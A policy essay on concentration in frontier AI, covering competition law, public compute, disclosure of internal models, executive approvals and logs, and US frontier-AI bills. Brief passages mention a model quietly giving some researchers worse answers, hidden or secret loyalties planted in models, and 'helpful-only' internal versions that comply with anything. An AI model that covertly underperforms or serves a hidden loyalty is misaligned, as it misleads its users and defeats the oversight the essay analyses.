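People who agree about these mechanisms can still disagree about what to do because they have different expectations of the technology, especially of how much harm it could let one person do. In cybersecurity, strong attack tools are already available for anyone to download, and the harm so far has been far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Defenders can also repair software, so a dangerous period may end. Biology could be worse because protecting people from a pathogen takes longer than patching software. The case for restricting access to a few monitored providers is therefore strongest for AI that could help someone make biological weapons, and much weaker for AI in general.

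People also disagree about how large leads will become. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI may become a de facto world government. If that is likely, competition will end anyway, and it makes sense to plan a shared project before one company or country wins. If leads stay at a few months, a single project would create a monopoly that the market would not have produced. The evidence from 2026 fits short leads better. Research has sped up at Anthropic, but OpenAI and Anthropic still proved the same famous conjecture on the same day.

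The hardest disagreement is about supervisors. The US government spotted a possible danger in June and acted within days, but it used nationality as its test and kept its later review framework secret. Companies have also made questionable decisions. Anthropic, for example, let its model quietly give some researchers worse answers. With several developers, a customer or an official can turn to another company when one supervisor fails, whereas a single project has only its internal checks. Hadshar and colleagues ask what would stop such a project from ignoring those checks once it was powerful enough.

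Governments could still merge competing projects later if theft or misuse became unmanageable, but they would find it much harder to break up a single project that already had far better AI than they did. Unless leads grow much larger than they are now, this is a good reason to keep several developers and to restrict their most dangerous functions separately.

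## Measures that would spread access or hold gatekeepers to account

Keeping several developers in business while restricting only their models' most dangerous functions would require rules that mostly don't exist yet. Competition law could help keep the number of developers from shrinking, and disclosure laws could require developers to tell officials what they hold back. These laws wouldn't do much to stop an executive or a president from misusing a model, so companies and governments also need internal controls.

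### Mergers, hiring deals and separation

Merger control lets an authority block a purchase that would reduce competition, or attach conditions to it. AI companies have often avoided outright purchases. Microsoft, for example, licensed Inflection's technology and hired most of its staff. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treated this as a merger but cleared it in September 2024. It later concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify as mergers it could investigate. Merger control can therefore apply to hiring deals, but mostly not to the investments and supply contracts through which cloud companies gained their influence.

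Stricter merger control could hurt the start-ups it is meant to help, because many investors back them in the hope of selling to a large company and may invest less if authorities block such sales. Authorities can limit this damage by opposing only purchases by companies that already have a frontier model or a very large cloud business, which leaves start-ups with plenty of other buyers.

A government could require separation by forbidding any company that rents compute to AI developers from owning a competing developer. This would force Google to give up either its cloud business or DeepMind. A milder rule would let Google keep both if it offered outside developers the same prices and delivery dates it gives DeepMind. No major competition authority has imposed either rule on an AI developer.

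The best historical evidence comes from AT&T, which settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to license its patents without royalties and to stay out of other industries. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) reports that the settlement opened more than 7,800 patents to other companies. Economists found a 15% increase in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications, and small and medium-sized companies accounted for a significant share of the new patents. The settlement also revealed that AT&T had invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but had kept them off the market to protect its existing business.

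The AT&T case supports opening up a dominant company's technology better than it supports separation, because the settlement did both at once. The settlement also came after AT&T's telephone monopoly had paid for the research. Corrigan cites work showing that competition increases innovation up to a point, after which thin profits leave companies with too little to invest. That is a serious problem when chips cost tens of billions of dollars and cloud companies provide much of the money. Breaking those ties could weaken Anthropic and leave Google's own laboratory with less competition. Equal treatment seems the better first remedy, but it is hard to enforce because the price Google charges its own laboratory is only an entry in its accounts.

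### Public compute

Governments can also buy chips and award time on them to universities, start-ups and public agencies. The table compares several programmes with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

| Programme | Size | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource pilot, at its launch in 2024 | Time on several shared machines | About 5,000 | 0.3% |
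| JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips | About 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Solstice, which the US Department of Energy announced in October 2025 | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | About 230,000 | 13% |
| The EU's planned "gigafactories" | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | 400,000–500,000 with H100s, or 0.9–1.2 million with Blackwell chips | 23–29%, or 53–66% |

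The conversions are approximate, and the two largest entries are plans. The comparison also overstates the public programmes' relative capacity, because OpenAI's compute keeps growing while governments build their machines. A developer can also use a large part of its chips for a single model, whereas a public machine serves many projects. A university that won 1% of JUPITER's time would have the equivalent of 240 H100s.

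Public compute on this scale will not produce a rival to the strongest closed models, but it can be useful without doing so. Just loading Kimi K3 takes the memory of 18 H100s, so JUPITER could in principle hold more than a thousand copies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* suggests asking whether researchers can test developers' claims and work on alternatives without depending on the companies they are evaluating, which is a reasonable standard. A few thousand chips provide much of what researchers need to do this with open-weight models. For closed models, they also need the developer's permission, however much public hardware they have.

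Critics can fairly object that such programmes send public money to Nvidia and the large cloud companies. That is hard to avoid while Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. Governments can at least ask for bids from several suppliers and write software that also runs on other companies' chips.

### A duty to serve competitors

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues for nondiscriminatory access to data, compute and models, modelled on the rules that once stopped internet providers from favouring their own services. It cites research that closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, even though open models are often cheaper. It attributes this to customers building their software around one developer's interface. When OpenAI changed how other programs connect to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

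American companies can normally choose whom they do business with. The essential-facilities doctrine is a narrow exception that dates to a 1912 case about railway companies that controlled the Mississippi crossings at St Louis. Courts usually require the excluded competitor to prove the four elements set out in *MCI v. AT&T*, a 1983 appeals court decision about AT&T's refusal to connect MCI to its local telephone networks. Windsurf, the coding tool that lost most of its access to Claude in June 2025, is a useful example for applying this test.

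1. A monopolist controls the facility. Anthropic would win on this point, because OpenAI and Google were selling comparable models. Courts generally look for a dominant market share, often two-thirds or more, along with barriers that keep others out.
2. Competitors cannot practically or reasonably duplicate the facility. Windsurf could not have built a frontier model, but other companies had built them, and Windsurf offered its users Gemini instead. Courts ask whether an alternative is workable, and it may be somewhat worse or more expensive.
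3. The monopolist denies the facility to a competitor. Windsurf competed with Claude Code, so it probably meets this condition, although its users could still connect their own Claude accounts. A hospital or law firm would fail here because it doesn't compete with Anthropic.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide access. Anthropic had been supplying Windsurf for some time, and Windsurf was willing to pay. Anthropic's best defence would have been its shortage of compute. For a model such as Mythos, it could also argue that it had no safe way to serve the applicant.

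Windsurf would therefore lose on the first two elements, and so would anyone else suing over today's frontier models. The claim would be much stronger against a developer two years ahead of everyone else. Even then, the courts might be too slow to help. MCI sued in 1974 and waited almost nine years for the appeals court's decision, whereas open-weight models trail the frontier by months.

The essential facilities doctrine is also legally uncertain. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said it had never recognised the doctrine and declined to do so then. The justices worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and turn judges into price regulators.

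Congress could avoid these problems by writing the duty into law. A developer that sells a model to the public would have to sell it to competitors on the same terms it offers similar customers, and give notice before withdrawing it. Even a month's notice would have helped Windsurf a great deal.

A duty to sell on equal terms would still let a developer ban distillation and require a security check, as long as it applied both to every customer. These conditions address the objection developers would raise, that the duty forces them to serve companies that want to copy their models or cannot use them safely. A more serious problem is that a developer could avoid the duty by selling nothing. If the law burdens developers only when they sell a strong model, some will keep more of their best models for themselves.

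### What the Digital Markets Act reaches

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts duties on large platforms without requiring anyone to win a monopoly case first. The European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service. A company normally qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and if the service has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% if it repeats the offence.

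Some of the Act's duties are closely relevant to the disputes over AI. A gatekeeper may not use data that its business customers generate on its service to compete with them. If the Act applied to hosted models, a developer could not study traffic from another company's coding tool to improve its own. Gatekeepers must also let users take their data elsewhere and give other companies the same access to an operating system's features that their own products get.

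As of late 2026, the Act still does not cover AI models as such. It lists ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not general-purpose models. The Commission can investigate whether to add a service, but adding one would require the European Parliament and member states to amend the law.

The Act can still apply to AI products that belong to a listed category. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, and one that books travel through other companies might count as a virtual assistant. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to Android features that Gemini uses.

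Designating cloud services under the EU's Digital Markets Act would help less than supporters might hope. The Act's explicit duty to offer business users fair and nondiscriminatory terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. A start-up could move its data out of Amazon's cloud more easily, but it would gain no right to the chips it needs or to a model it has lost access to.

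European competition law may do more to help companies that are refused access. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let a charging app run on Android Auto, its software for cars. It held that a dominant company can break the law by refusing access to a platform it built for outside developers, even if the platform is not indispensable to them. Models that AI companies sell through programming interfaces look like such platforms. A complainant would still have to prove dominance, which Windsurf would have struggled to do in the United States.

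### Disclosure of internal models

These duties don't help if nobody outside the company knows a model exists. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models and send the state confidential summaries of those assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

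*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, the EU's rules and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What authorities learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it doesn't define "extensively", one of the words that trigger duties | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | The underlying test results |
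| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined word | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers | The test results, and which internal systems a registered developer has |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, with exceptions | A general safety framework; a detailed report when the model reaches the market | Details of a model that never reaches the market |
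| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Only on paper, because enforcement starts with external release | Code, data and weights on request | Models that nobody knows to ask about |

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps. The laws are unclear about which internal uses they cover. They are also written as if a model stays much the same after an assessment, but a developer can retrain an internal model continuously. If it did so every night, the model would change about ninety times between quarterly summaries. Finally, regulators need to know what a company has before they can ask for details, and only the company can tell them.

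OpenAI used its mathematics model for at least five weeks before any release. A developer could start and finish a project of that length between two of the quarterly summaries required by California's SB 53. The summaries are about catastrophic risk, so the state could receive a compliant summary and still not learn that a company was years ahead in mathematics. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes proof.

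The European position is less settled than the table suggests. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use. The main argument for applying it is that the phrase "putting into service" includes a provider's use of its own system. Another is that the Act covers some systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output.

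However, one exception covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and another covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A developer could claim that a model used to develop its successor falls under both. The claim is weaker if the same model is also used to review contracts or screen job applicants. The exceptions are therefore most likely to cover automated AI research, which is also the use most likely to widen a developer's lead.

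Regulators watch other industries much more closely than they watch AI. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. In ARI (2026), a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits before both internal and external deployment. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

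Developers reasonably worry that disclosures will leak to competitors and spies. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence for that reason. Confidential reports to a small, well-protected office would reduce the risk, and inspectors could read sensitive material on the company's premises without taking copies. Requiring a new audit after every change would be unworkable. A simpler rule would require notice whenever an internal model beats the best public one by a set margin on an agreed test, or whenever one project uses more than a set amount of compute.

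California still has to decide how to apply its law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects those choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Sharing access and restraining executives

Outsiders can learn about a dangerous capability from disclosure, but they need access to use it. If developers shared their strongest models with several independent parties, as Forethought recommends, a legislature's auditors would have the same model as the president's staff and could use it to look for illegal orders or hidden changes in government software.

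British and American government testers have examined models before release, and METR has worked inside Anthropic, but these groups had only temporary access for testing. An institution meant to check a powerful user would need the model for its daily work, with enough compute and trained staff to use it.

More users also mean more chances of misuse or theft. Developers can lower that risk by giving institutions hosted access without the weights, but then the executive whom the institution is supposed to check could cut off that access. Keeping a copy in a data centre controlled by a separate body would make access harder to withdraw, but it would also make the weights easier to steal. For a court or a legislature, the added risk of theft seems worth accepting once a model could substantially help someone seize power, which is probably not the case yet.

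An executive at an AI company who wants to run its strongest model without safeguards should need other people's approval. Suppose an improper request needs three approvals, and each approver has a 20% chance of giving in. If they decide independently, all three will give in 0.8% of the time. If the chief executive chose all three and they tend to act together, the figure could be close to 20%. Because the protection depends on the approvers' independence, at least one of them should report to the board or an outside body.

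Logs of who used the model, for what purpose and with how much compute need the same independence. A company could send an outside auditor a copy of each entry as it is made. Forethought also wants developers to share how they use their compute, which could reveal thousands of agents working on an unexplained project.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one company's system would then not spread to every unit, and the failure of one company would not leave the armed forces without AI. Forethought also recommends ensuring that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup, and adopting a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests.

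But a government with several suppliers can also replace one that objects. When Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, the Pentagon could turn to other companies. Competition between suppliers can weaken such limits. Congress could prevent this by writing the most important limits into law, which would bind every supplier and the government.

### Rules against helping to seize power

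Developers can also train models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, that contains a short list of absolute prohibitions. One forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. The constitution says such seizures have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials. It asks Claude to refuse as one of those "many hands" might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

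Under the constitution, the legitimacy of power depends on whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is less specific about coups, but it rules out using OpenAI's models to erode people's participation in civic processes.

Forethought also asks that models that do AI research refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty into a new model. A firm rule suits this case because legitimate researchers seldom need either kind of help. A rule about political advice is much harder to write, since someone planning a campaign and someone planning to undermine an election can begin with the same questions.

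These rules are weakest against the people who most need restraining. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. Kwon and Casper say developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Claude's constitution would not restrain an executive with access to such a version. Someone could also divide a plot into small tasks that each look harmless.

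Model rules are still useful if a company combines them with the approvals and logs described above. An executive who wanted to misuse the model would then have to request a version without the rules, and the request would be a warning sign. The rules also protect against misuse by customers, including governments, who can't retrain the model. Outsiders would have more reason to rely on the rules if independent groups regularly tested the internal versions as well as the public one.

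### Reasons, appeals and guarantees for allies

Governments can hold developers to account, but the US government's restrictions in June 2026 lacked most of the protections Americans would expect from an ordinary licensing office. Defense One (2026) reports that the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered under the order of 2 June. The process is classified, and Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* warns that developers may not know the criteria.

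In a fairer process, officials would first publish criteria for restricting a model, such as the kinds of attack it must be able to carry out. They would then give the developer written reasons and hear its reply within days. Anthropic could have presented its evidence that weaker models could do the same things at a hearing in the first week of the June suspension.

Officials can't always reveal their intelligence sources, but courts already have ways to handle secret evidence, for instance by showing it to a judge and to lawyers with security clearances.

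Emergency orders need a time limit as well. In federal court, a restraining order that a judge issues without hearing the other side generally expires after 14 days unless extended. The controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days. Under a similar limit, a judge would have had to review the evidence while the controls were still in force.

Allied countries need a different kind of protection because their citizens have little say in American politics. In an agreement like the one Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, the United States could promise to give notice before suspending access, keep safety institutes and hospitals connected during a suspension, and limit emergency exceptions to a few weeks. It might break that promise in a real crisis. Breaking it would be harder if allied data centres already held working copies of the model, but the US government would then have to accept a greater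 risk of theft. A notice period alone would be a more modest goal, but it would at least give users time to switch to another model.

### The three bills in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its first version on 23 July, after publishing a longer draft called the Great American AI Act in June. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes independent audits, incident reports and duties that vary with the developer's size.

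The bill's sponsors wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it was harmful as written because it overrode state laws so broadly. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

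Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would also leave stronger state laws in place. Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and Hashim and colleagues compare how much power each regulator would have.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
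| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal power over a release | The government can block dangerous models | Every advanced model needs approval first | The Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | A licensing system | Binding standards set by the government |

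SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It is also the most relevant to hidden capability, because its evaluators would test models before both internal and external use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow and human oversight of AI research.

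Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But verifiers that compete for developers' business may also compete by being lenient.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) responds to an earlier proposal for private assessors. It says government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are roughly five frontier developers. It adds that the strength of any such check depends on the government's testing centre, which would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* doubts that federal review is an improvement if intelligence officials and large technology companies shape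 it.

The bills' supporters have been less specific about how a developer could challenge a decision. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" but does not describe an appeals process. The Administrative Procedure Act would fill part of the gap, since it lets federal courts overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. Congress exempted export controls from that law, and a blocked developer would be much better protected if the new regulator had no such exemption.

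Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a court to block a release, and the model would have to pose an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Such a rule would have made the abrupt June shutdown much harder. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft is weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A short emergency order that a judge must then confirm would meet much of that objection and still give the developer a hearing.

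All three congressional bills mainly address whether a developer may release or use a model. But a government could approve a model and still pressure its developer to serve only favoured companies. To prevent that, Congress would have to bar officials from choosing customers except under published criteria, and give rejected applicants the right to an explanation and an independent review.

Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. In the meantime, the government could stop a model before it had set the standards developers are expected to meet. Congress could avoid this by making the rules on reasons, time limits and appeals take effect on the same day as the emergency power.
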